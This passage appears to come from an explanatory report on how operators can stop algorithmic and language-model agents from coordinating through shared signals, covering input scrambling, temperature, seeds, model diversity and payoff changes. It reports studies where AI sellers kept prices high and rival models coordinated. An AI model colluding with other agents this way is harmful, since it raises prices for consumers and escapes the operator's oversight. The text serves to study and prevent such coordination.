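An operator could scramble the input instead, but a little scrambling may not be enough. Suppose the operator sometimes replaces the digit each seller sees with a separate coin toss. The two sellers need their readings to match 60% of the time, and to bring the match rate below that, the operator would have to replace each reading more than 55% of the time.

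Staggering when sellers set their prices stopped simple Q-learning sellers from keeping prices high, but not those that could see their rival's current price. It would probably do little against a signal that lasts, such as the day of the week. One petrol station could raise its price at nine on Thursday and another at ten, and both would still be following the same signal.

**Independent randomness** can come from raising a language model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1.4, the correlation between bidders that ran the same model fell from 0.07 to about zero by their strictest measure. The bids also became much more scattered, so the operator loses some consistency. Giving each program its own random seed would sacrifice less consistency and would stop identical copies from experimenting in step. But neither change prevents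 an agent from deliberately following a public signal.

The evidence that using different models prevents coordination is mixed. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between different models' bids. But in Ezaki's experiment, some models from rival companies interpreted a random identifier the same way, and in Lee's markets, mixing Gemini and Claude sellers raised their profits. Buying from several developers therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will behave independently. It can also interfere with useful signals, as when Hayler's models disagreed about what a light meant.

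Learners that avoid dominated actions come with the strongest guarantee, but only in some markets. Nisan and Zerah proved that where undercutting always pays, these learners end up setting prices close to the competitive level, whatever outside signal they see. They offer no protection in the matching game or a bank run, where neither action is always worse. They could do harm in a shared fishery, because fishing harder always brings in a bigger catch today, and boats that used such learners would probably exhaust the stock.

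Changing the payoffs can make finding the signal unnecessary. The fund that Anand and colleagues studied has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay 1 to each investor who redeems early. If it paid 0.8 instead, it would have to sell only 1. Those who stay would then receive the same amount however many others left, so they would have no reason to run, whatever the signal. But investors who really needed their money early would lose a fifth of it.
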